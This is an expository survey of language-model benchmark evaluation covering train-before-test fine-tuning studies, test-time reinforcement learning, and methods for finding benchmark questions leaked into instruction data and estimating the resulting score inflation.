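The best support for the teaching account comes from long mathematical reasoning and multi-step software work. Success on these tasks depends on habits such as checking intermediate results throughout a long response. A solved example or an instruction may show the model such a habit without making the model maintain it.

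## Experiments that train every model for the task before testing

Prompts and soft prompts prepare a model only lightly for a benchmark. A more thorough approach, called train-before-test, fine-tunes every model on the same task-specific data before comparing their scores. If a model leads because it has had more training on that kind of task, its lead should shrink once the others have been trained on it too. In the main experiments most leads did shrink, including some very large ones that tuned models held over their base versions. These results are hard to interpret, however, because the extra training can teach real skills or bring out memorised answers as well as making a model familiar with the task.

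### Older and newer base models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose models that Hugging Face's leaderboard listed as "pretrained" and whose technical reports did not mention fine-tuning. They also needed to know how many tokens each model had trained on, because they estimated pre-training compute as six times parameters times tokens.

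They split the models at November 2023, since technical reports from about then onwards began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, and ε is random noise. The number of interest is θ, the average accuracy lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

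Suppose α is 0.15 for each tenfold increase in compute and the threshold is 10²² operations (both values are invented). An older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.15 = 40% on MMLU. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 47.3%, and the older model would need about three times as much compute to match it.

The estimate of θ was 0.073 (about 7 points) on MMLU and 0.191 (about 19 points) on GSM8K, both statistically significant. The exact date of the split made little difference. With a cutoff in September 2023 or January 2024, the lead was 5 to 8 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K.

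### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems from two public datasets. They trained each model on the data three times. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant.

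The older models gained much more from the training than the newer ones. Some rose from chance level by more than ten points, while most newer models improved only a little, as one would expect if they had already received a lot of similar training.

The researchers also produced such a lead themselves by training copies of older models on the task data for one pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead, so task training alone is enough to produce a lead of this size. When both groups then received the same further task training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

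The training settings may have suited the older models better. To check this, the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The older models' half-point lead on MMLU became a half-point lead for the newer models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models lead mainly because they have trained more on the test task. In their causal model, a newer training date can raise the score through task practice or in some other way. They estimate that it adds 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K through practice, and about zero in other ways. These estimates depend on the assumption that the fine-tuning was long enough to make any earlier practice irrelevant. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so other causes could still account for up to about 6 points in either direction.

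The GSM8K result could have another explanation, because fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems probably teaches a model some maths as well as the form of the answer. Newer models may have led at first because better pre-training data had taught them more maths, a real but easily learned skill that older models then gained from the same fine-tuning. This is less of a concern on MMLU, because practice on other tests' questions can teach only a small part of its 57 subjects.

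### Separating practice from leaked questions

Leaked test questions could also have given newer models an advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined this with ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by the cloze method. They rewrote both as multiple-choice tests with lettered options and switched MMLU to cloze scoring. The table shows the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

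| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Multiple-choice prompt | Multiple-choice prompt, after task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are significant, and all three favour the newer models. The questions and correct answers are the same in every column, so a model that had memorised them should have had some advantage with cloze scoring too. But the newer models led only when they had to pick a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

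Leakage could still produce this pattern if the leaked copies included the letters, since a model might remember that the answer is C without giving the right wording a higher probability. The last column is harder to explain by leakage, because the older models caught up after task training. For ARC and HellaSwag, that training used the same multiple-choice questions from other tests, which gave the older models practice with letters but presumably not the leaked answers.

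These results concern the average gap between two groups of models, so they don't rule out leakage in a particular model or leakage that helped both groups equally.

The pattern is similar on tests that are less likely to have leaked. GPQA restricts access to its questions, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was fairly new when the study began. Newer models still led by about 1.5 points on each, and multiple-choice practice reduced both leads to 0.2 points or less. Keeping a test's questions secret therefore doesn't stop developers from training for its format.

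### Where equal training only partly works

On two other benchmarks, newer models kept a significant lead after the same fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4. On the hardest MATH problems (Level 5), it fell from 1.6 points to 1.3. On BBH it fell from 2.5 points to 1.5 and was no longer significant.

The practice data may not have matched these tests well. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten, so the models got little practice with the letters E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead fell from 4.9 points before training to 1.6 after it, which was not significant. The mismatch seems to explain at least part of the MMLU-Pro result.

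They offer a similar explanation for MATH, whose problems contain far more typeset equations than the practice data, but they did not test it. Newer models may instead be better at hard maths. A lead that remains after task training can reflect real ability or unsuitable practice data, and an evaluator would have to try other practice data to tell which.

### Instruction-tuned models and changes in rank

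Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Newer models scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K. After all the models were trained for the task, the differences shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points. The initial differences were somewhat smaller than among base models, perhaps because most instruction data include some material that prepares models for benchmarks.

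They were still large, and the researchers suggest that this reflects a change in developers' goals for tuning. The developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat mainly wanted people to prefer the models' replies, and Meta's Llama 2 report included no benchmark results for the chat versions. Later developers explicitly tried to raise benchmark scores. The gap between a base model and its tuned version therefore depends partly on when the developer tuned it, even on the same benchmark.

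Task training also changes how models rank. Among the 56 base models, the average shift was 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and the largest shifts were 16 and 21. Before training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model was at chance level on MMLU. Pythia's pre-training data probably contained very little task practice. After training, the three families had similar scores at equal compute.

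Task training also makes it possible to detect ability in smaller models. Before it, the older models scored above chance on MMLU only if their pretraining used at least about 10²² operations, roughly the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After training on 64,000 questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model learns to use answer letters long after its cloze scores begin to rise.

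### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If unequal training for the tests distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks rank models differently, because each model will have been trained for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

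Average agreement between pairs of benchmarks, measured with Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it. This means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The study included the base and instruction-tuned versions of 24 models. On Natural Questions Open, a trivia test with written answers, the two versions of a model ranked an average of 12 places apart before training, usually with the base version ahead. Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its tuned version 24th, while Yi-6B ranked 8th and its tuned version 41st. After training, the average gap fell to just under 5 places, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 3rd and 4th. The exact places are uncertain because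 the published ranking allows models to swap places when their scores are too close to separate statistically.

The tuned models rank low on this test before task training, probably because of the format of their answers, which may be full sentences. Task training can correct habits learned in tuning and also make up for a base model's lack of practice.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, after training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the models' scores across all 24 tests, up from 70% before. Among Qwen models alone, the figure was 93%. Models with more pre-training compute tended to score higher on this factor. The researchers call the factor "potential", meaning how well a model can do after adaptation.

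Fine-tuning might create this agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted text from 2025 that it could not have seen in pre-training. The ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so at least for base models, the agreement seems to come from something already present before fine-tuning. For tuned models, τ was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores, so this measure is less informative for tuned models.

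The choice of benchmarks may have made the agreement look stronger. Zhang and colleagues dropped six candidate benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and included only two tests that require written answers. Agreement also doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. If some models really were specialists in one field, a method that mostly ranked models by size would hide it.

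Fine-tuning every model takes a lot of computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 processors for fine-tuning, compared with about 400 for the evaluation itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save some of that time by running fewer benchmarks, because results carry over better from one benchmark to another after fine-tuning. Many recent benchmarks also have no training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

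### Practice on the test questions without their answers

When a benchmark has no training set, the evaluator has to find training data elsewhere, and the choice can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on Math-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. This experiment used only one model, so it does not show how much a comparison between models would change. Some of the effect could cancel out if every model trained on the same data.

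Wang and Heckel propose training a model on the test questions themselves, in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model practises repeatedly on a single question with a known answer. It writes 32 responses at a time and receives a reward for each correct one. This mainly teaches the model what a usable answer looks like.

The second stage uses the benchmark's other questions without their answers. The model again writes 32 responses to each question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Suppose 20 responses give the answer 7, eight give 9, and four contain no readable answer. The responses with 7 receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 20/32 = 0.625. Training then makes each response more or less probable according to its reward minus this average, which is +0.375 for the responses with 7 and −0.625 for the rest. The model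 becomes more likely to answer 7 and less likely to write something unreadable, whether or not 7 is right.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and variants that other researchers had made from it by supervised tuning or reinforcement learning. In the published scores, the variants beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the two stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several variants. The average gap was also small for the 1.5B models, and on Math-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

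DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's worked solutions, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that this kind of training can improve reasoning itself, while many of the other variants seem to have mostly become more familiar with the task.

The 27-point figure probably overstates the effect of the practice. Wang and Heckel took the initial scores from earlier papers but ran the later tests themselves under uniform conditions, so some of the gap may have closed because the prompts and sampling settings now matched. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model have the same weakness. The table compares the scores, in per cent, of the base model, Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, Oat-Zero-3B.

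| Benchmark | Base, published | Trained version, published | Base, after practice | Trained version, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 12.5 |

The gap on Math-500 falls from 49.4 points to 5.8. The base model reached 40% after this practice, so its initial score of 0.6% almost certainly understated its ability in maths. However, the trained version's scores fell on both tests, possibly because the test conditions differed. Its remaining lead on OlympiadBench is only 2.9 points, but its score is still nearly a third higher than the base model's.

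The method takes less time than ordinary task training. Testing Qwen3-0.6B directly on GSM8K took 19 minutes. The whole process with the two stages of practice took 6.6 times as long, compared with 32 times as long for supervised training on the large maths datasets. The method also depended less on the choice of data. Changing the single question in the first stage changed the Math-500 score by less than a point.

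Training on the task before testing can also help instruction-tuned models. On MIMIC-CDM, a test of diagnosis from patient records, it raised the score of the base model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and that of the instruction-tuned MedGemma-3-4B-it from 69.4% to 86%. A low score on a specialised test can therefore mislead an evaluator about either kind of model.

The second stage can fail badly on its own. Without the single solved question, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on MIMIC-CDM, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. Its accuracy was 25%. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look different, so agreement between responses is a poor guide to correctness.

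### Whether this practice brings out memorised answers

Wang and Heckel tested whether models trained on test questions, without the answers, were simply adapting to those particular questions. They split Math-500 into two halves of 250 questions, trained a range of models on one half, and tested them on both. The models scored only slightly lower on the unseen half, so most of the improvement carries over to new questions from the same benchmark.

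However, the split cannot detect answers that a model memorised in pre-training. If all 500 problems were in the pre-training data, learning the answer format on one half could help the model recall memorised answers in the other.

This is a serious possibility for Qwen2.5-Math, which many researchers suspect of having memorised Math-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B version with random rewards and with rewards for matching wrong majority answers. Both noticeably raised its Math-500 score. The same training barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score, or lowered it. On newly generated arithmetic problems, rewards for correct answers reliably improved Qwen's performance, but random rewards did not.

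Memory may not explain all of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that a chat template sharply lowered the Qwen base model's initial score, and that much of the later improvement only restored the score it had without the template. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found signs of both recall and format learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with incorrect rewards, gave the correct Math-500 answers higher probabilities but became worse at predicting the text as a whole, a combination they attribute to recall. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this smaller gain may come from learning the format.

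Majority voting could have a similar effect. If a model has memorised its most common answer, the second stage will reinforce that answer. This matters most for the claim that the base model reasons nearly as well as its variants. They all share the same pre-training and could recall the same answers, so their Math-500 scores could converge without measuring how well any of them reasons.

Memorisation is unlikely to be the only reason the gap shrank. The gap was also small on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, and it shrank in the Llama models, which showed little sign of memorised answers in the random-reward experiments.

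Withholding the correct answers may also protect the test less than it appears to. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) compared how majority-vote rewards and correct-answer rewards change a model. In five models, the two pushed the parameters in almost the same direction. Wilson argues that wrong majority answers to different questions push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the useful changes add up. This suggests that the model mainly learns something general, not the answers to particular questions. The match holds only for small steps, and full training with the correct answers still produces better results.

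Majority-vote training can still fail on individual questions. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro eventually settles on one answer to each question, often a wrong one when the question is hard. If two answers start out close, chance differences in the first few samples can decide between them. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. Hwang and colleagues kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it.

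This kind of luck should mostly average out over 500 questions, but it could matter on AIME, where each year's test has only 30. Wang and Heckel average 32 responses per question, which normally reduces noise. But averaging helps little when training has led a model to give the same answer nearly every time, and getting one such question wrong by chance lowers the score by more than three points. Repeating the whole training several times would show how much the score varies.

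### Preparation or distortion

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train models for the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to accept it as good preparation. The researchers argue that evaluators should likewise stop trying to prohibit task practice and instead give it to every model. They doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, because outsiders can rarely tell what a model trained on.

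A developer who adds question-and-answer data to training may improve the product as well as the benchmark score. People use language models to answer questions and solve problems, and learning to predict the next word of a web page prepares a model poorly for that.

Others have treated the same practice as a fault. HELM counted it as contamination if a model had trained on data of the same kind as the test. When Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024, one reason the maintainers gave was that some models had possibly trained on "benchmark data or on data very similar to benchmark data". They singled out GSM8K because some instruction datasets included it.

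More recent work tends to separate training on related tasks from exposure to the test questions themselves. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a paper on choosing data for supervised tuning, makes this distinction and notes that the developers of a later version of FLAN removed 44 tasks related to MMLU from the tuning data. Developers can therefore avoid at least some training on the test task. This was easier for FLAN's developers, who worked with labelled datasets, than it would be for a developer filtering trillions of words of web text. Choosing a pre-training mixture by its benchmark results is even harder to rule out, because it may leave no recognisable practice questions in the data.

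Much of the disagreement depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Someone who will use a model as released has little reason to discount gains from training on the task, provided the skill it teaches is useful. Maths skill probably is useful, but skill at choosing between lettered options has few uses outside tests, and MMLU is meant to measure knowledge. If most of a model's lead on MMLU disappears with cloze scoring, the higher score is misleading even though the developer broke no rule.

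The distortion is greatest in claims about progress in pre-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve of the best score at each level of compute, first for the older models alone and then for all 56. Task training shrank the area between the two curves from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. A short period of fine-tuning could therefore supply most of the apparent improvement in efficiency. The researchers suspect that the same effect explains part of the reputation of some "high-quality" pre-training datasets. The developers of DCLM-Baseline, a leading dataset, selected web pages by comparing them with a popular post-training dataset.

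Training every model for the task before testing makes the comparison fair only if every model can get the same preparation. An evaluator can't fine-tune a model whose owner doesn't allow it, or match the training a company has done on private task data. For open models, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing both before task training, to show how ready a model is for use, and after it, to show what the model could achieve. Running both tests on a base model and its instruction-tuned version also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between them brief task training can close. For the Llama pair on Math-500, it closed about 44 of 49 points, although part of that may come from the change in test conditions.

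## Searches of instruction data for benchmark questions

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for benchmark questions to check whether a model had already seen them. Training every model for a task before testing it can't show this. Leaks in instruction data matter especially for comparisons with base models, because usually only the tuned version has trained on the leaked questions. Researchers have found large parts of several well-known benchmarks in public instruction datasets. The amount they find depends heavily on the search method, though, and a match alone doesn't show that the leak raised a model's score.

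### How test questions get into instruction data

Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions, and developers make some instruction data by rewriting the training questions as instructions. This is training on the test task, not contamination, as long as the test questions are left out. But public datasets sometimes include them. *K2-Horizon* lists this as one of three routes to contamination, along with web pages that quote benchmarks and synthetic data built from benchmark problems.

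Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. According to *Olmo 3*, the team had concentrated its own search on midtraining because earlier work suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Post-training comes later still, so by that reasoning its data need at least as careful a search.

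Benchmark questions can also enter instruction data through user chats, because people sometimes paste test questions into chatbots and developers reuse the chat logs as instructions. LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, contains a million conversations from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. Overlap can also arise because some benchmarks take their prompts from chats. WildBench, for example, has 1,024 tasks taken from logs of real conversations.

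A developer may also ask a language model to write new problems based on existing ones. If the originals include test questions, the new problems may be close copies, rewordings or translations of them.

Synthetic data can follow a benchmark closely without copying any of its questions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) wrote 33 example instructions covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, and used GPT-4o to generate almost 30,000 more from them. When they left out this data and their similar maths and coding data, the 8B model's IFEval score after supervised tuning fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. This is training on the test task, which a search for copied questions would not detect.

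### Matching runs of words

Most developers search for n-gram overlap. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes this to the method being simple and easy to apply to very large datasets.

Researchers who search instruction data for benchmark questions first have to choose which text to compare. Lambert and colleagues compared only the prompts, because developers often replace the responses in a dataset with new ones from a language model. *Olmo 3* matched questions, answers and reading passages separately. It relied mainly on the questions and used the other parts as supporting evidence when a question was short or edited.

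The program then lists every run of n tokens in the benchmark questions and looks for the same runs in each training example. Lambert and colleagues used runs of eight. In their rule, a token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token run that also appears in the training example. The question and the example overlap significantly if

matched tokens / all tokens in the test question > 0.5.

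All the matches must come from the same training example. The rule classes a dataset as contaminated if more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark overlap with it in this way.

Suppose a test question reads: "A baker sells 12 loaves of bread each morning and twice as many each afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell in a week?" A training example has the same text but says 15 loaves instead of 12. If each word or number counts as one token, the question has 25 tokens, and the changed number is the fourth. The first three tokens don't match either, because any run of eight tokens that includes one of them also includes the changed number. The other 21 tokens match, so the overlap is 21/25 = 84%, well above the threshold.

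Suppose the training example also has "half as many" instead of "twice as many", and "did" instead of "does". Only three of the 25 tokens differ, but the longest shared run is now seven tokens, so the overlap is zero.

A search whose first step requires a shared run of tokens will miss altered questions that lack one, even if its second step is more flexible. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, describes a search that shortlists every training example sharing at least eight consecutive tokens with a test prompt. The program then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the example if they are similar enough. The alignment would easily recognise the baker question with three changes, but the first step would not shortlist it because it no longer shares eight consecutive tokens with the original.

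Searching for shorter runs of matching tokens catches more edited questions but also flags more stock phrases. *K2-Horizon* raised the required length for questions from five tokens to eight.

Real rewordings can differ much more than the baker example. One MBPP exercise is to write a function "to flatten a given nested list structure". Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's midtraining data whose notes describe its input as a list "that may contain other lists" and its output as a flattened list. The task is the same, but the two texts share no run of eight words. The programs also differ: one keeps a stack of unfinished lists, and the other calls itself on each inner list. A model that learns from the training example still learns how to solve the exercise.

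### Embeddings and language-model judges

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. This can catch a rewording, but it also flags questions that only share a subject or a style. Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings and chose n-grams instead, because they found it hard to tell paraphrases from ordinary similarity.

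Different search methods can give very different results. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, compares four methods on the same datasets. In one dataset, exact matching found 0.00% of BBH, 8-grams found 0.02%, and embeddings found 26.82%, which fell to 9.1% after a language model checked the embedding matches. In another, embeddings found 20.76% of BBH, and the check reduced this to 0.4%.

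*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a search that combines these methods. The program first reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes templates that recur across the dataset, which would cause false matches. It then uses both n-gram overlap and embedding similarity to shortlist pairs of training samples and benchmark questions. A language model classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or solution method, a match in style only, or unrelated. The program removes samples that the model rates as severely contaminated.

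NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal, and on a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The alterations included paraphrasing, translation and cropping. The judge flagged 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and only one unrelated question.

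Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a judge to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. They counted a training text as equivalent to a test question if it posed the same task or a broader one, or supplied the key idea for solving it. By this definition, every MBPP exercise and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one equivalent.

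They then tried the standard search methods on the equivalent pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures may understate how well the standard methods work, because the Olmo team had already searched some of the data and removed matches of the kind these methods catch.

The 100% figure for MBPP also needs some caution. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent. The researchers checked 100 training texts per exercise in each dataset. With independent errors at that rate, an exercise with no true equivalent would almost always get at least one false one:

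1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰⁰ = 99.7%.

The actual error rate was probably much lower. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, and about a quarter of the CodeForces problems ended up with no match. The judge also missed some true matches, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was part of the other.

Equivalents in this broad sense are hard to avoid, because almost any large collection of code will include standard exercises such as flattening a nested list. This overlap is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to test models on new problems, but much less serious for a benchmark of routine programming.

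### Overlap in public instruction datasets

Lambert and colleagues searched public datasets for benchmark questions while assembling the training data for Tülu 3. The table gives some of their results, each as the share of a benchmark's questions that overlap with a dataset under their 8-gram rule. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

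| Dataset | Contents | Benchmark | Questions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | coding problems | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | maths problems | MATH | 18.2% |
| Daring-Anteater | mixed instructions | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | user chats | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | user chats | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | user chats | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | user chats | HumanEval | 17.7% |
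| LMSYS-Chat-1M | user chats | BBH | 10.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | user chats | MMLU | 10.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | user chats | GSM8K | 8.9% |

Evol CodeAlpaca overlaps with 116 of HumanEval's 164 problems. To remove the overlap, Lambert and colleagues deleted 3.5% of the dataset, or about 3,900 training examples. That is more than 30 for each matched problem, so the dataset probably contained many variants of the same problems. They also deleted 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR and left LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT out of the training data.

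Later reports from developers give much smaller percentages, but they mostly measure something else. *K2-Horizon* searched all its training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in the instruction data for reasoning. It removed 88,625 documents, about two-thirds from four datasets, one of them public instruction-style data. It removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores, so questions from the other 190 may remain.

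*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports overlap as a percentage of both the training data and the benchmark questions. NVIDIA removed 20,671 post-training samples, about 0.09% of the total, including 14,793 from the supervised tuning data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0%), in 22 of the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked. A tiny share of the training data can therefore cover a noticeable share of a test. The share of test questions matters more for the score, and only that figure is comparable to those in the table.

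These numbers cover only the samples NVIDIA removed. If the judge misses real leaks as often as it missed the synthetic ones, roughly 3,000 to 5,500 contaminated samples remain in the data, along with any that never reached the shortlist.

NVIDIA points out that a leak can also lead developers to pick a worse checkpoint, because they use the same benchmarks to monitor training and choose between checkpoints.

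### Retraining without the overlapping chats

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between their instruction data and benchmark prompts, then retrained models without the overlapping data. Their method, CoDIT, generates responses for instruction tuning by favouring tokens to which a tuned model assigns much higher probability than its base version does. The instructions came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the researchers checked them against three benchmarks on which a language model grades open-ended replies. The table gives the share of each benchmark's prompts that matched an instruction.

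| Type of match | MT-Bench (80 prompts) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts) | WildBench (1,024 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 32.50% | 23.73% | 0.20% |
| n-gram | 51.25% | 39.01% | 2.05% |
| Embedding | 46.25% | 32.05% | 0.68% |

The paper describes these figures as shares of the LMSYS instructions in one place and as shares of the benchmark prompts in another. The second description must be right, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts. For example, 32.50% of MT-Bench is 26 prompts, and 23.73% of AlpacaEval is 191. The n-grams are runs of 13 characters, not words, and two texts match if their similarity is at least 0.8.

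The researchers then removed the instructions with n-gram matches and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset. The CoDIT datasets still produced better models than the alternatives, so the overlap doesn't explain their lead. It is harder to tell how much the overlap had raised the scores, because most of the original datasets had far more than 80,000 examples, including about 250,000 in each CoDIT dataset. The next table compares the results before and after. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates in per cent, and WildBench has its own scale.

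| Training data | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, filtered | WildBench, original | WildBench, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDIT-Gemma3 | 72.85 | 69.60 | 54.12 | 52.05 |
| CoDIT-Qwen3-8B | 55.30 | 53.49 | 48.34 | 46.82 |
| Gemma-2-LMSYS | 31.87 | 30.13 | 36.20 | 33.75 |
| Magpie-Pro | 31.64 | 32.20 | 26.85 | 26.52 |
| WebR-Pro | 34.46 | 35.93 | 37.19 | 39.39 |

Only the first three datasets use LMSYS instructions. On AlpacaEval, these three lost about 2 to 3 points while the last two gained slightly, which could be a small effect of the overlap. But the LMSYS datasets also lost about 2 points on WildBench, where hardly any prompts overlapped, so much of the loss probably has another cause, such as the smaller amount of data. Overlap with 39% of AlpacaEval's prompts does not seem to have raised the win rates by much.

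This may be partly because these benchmarks have no answer key. The reply leaked with a request for advice is just one of many possible replies, whereas a maths problem can leak along with its only correct answer.

### From overlap to inflated scores

The effect of a leak on a benchmark score is roughly

inflation = s × d,

where s is the share of test questions that leaked and d is the amount by which the leak raised accuracy on those questions. As an illustration, suppose a developer trained a model on NuminaMath-TIR without removing the 18.2% overlap with MATH, and this raised the model's accuracy on the matched problems by 40 points. The overall score would rise by 0.182 × 40 = 7.3 points. The 40 points are an assumption, not a measurement.

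The model's ability without the leak limits how large d can be. If the model would have solved 85% of the matched problems anyway, the leak can add at most 15 points on those problems and 2.7 points overall. The same leak can therefore inflate a weak model's score much more than a strong one's. The formula also assumes that the leak doesn't change the model's score on the other questions. If training on leaked questions helps the model solve other problems in the benchmark's style, the total effect will be larger. Researchers can measure both effects by planting test questions in training data.

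An auditor who cannot retrain the model might estimate d by comparing its accuracy on matched and unmatched questions, but the matched questions may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data.

The base model can help correct for this if the leak is only in the instruction data. Suppose a base model scores 50% on the matched questions and 40% on the rest, and its tuned version scores 80% and 60%. Tuning added 30 points on the matched questions and 20 on the others, so the estimate of d is 10 points, rather than the 20-point gap between the tuned scores. This assumes that tuning without the leak would have added the same number of points to both groups.

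Wei and colleagues checked for overlap between FLAN's test questions and its pre-training data, and found no evidence that the overlap had substantially affected the results. FLAN's base model was trained on the same data, so this check could not have revealed a leak in the instruction data. They guarded against such a leak mainly by keeping whole types of task out of tuning.

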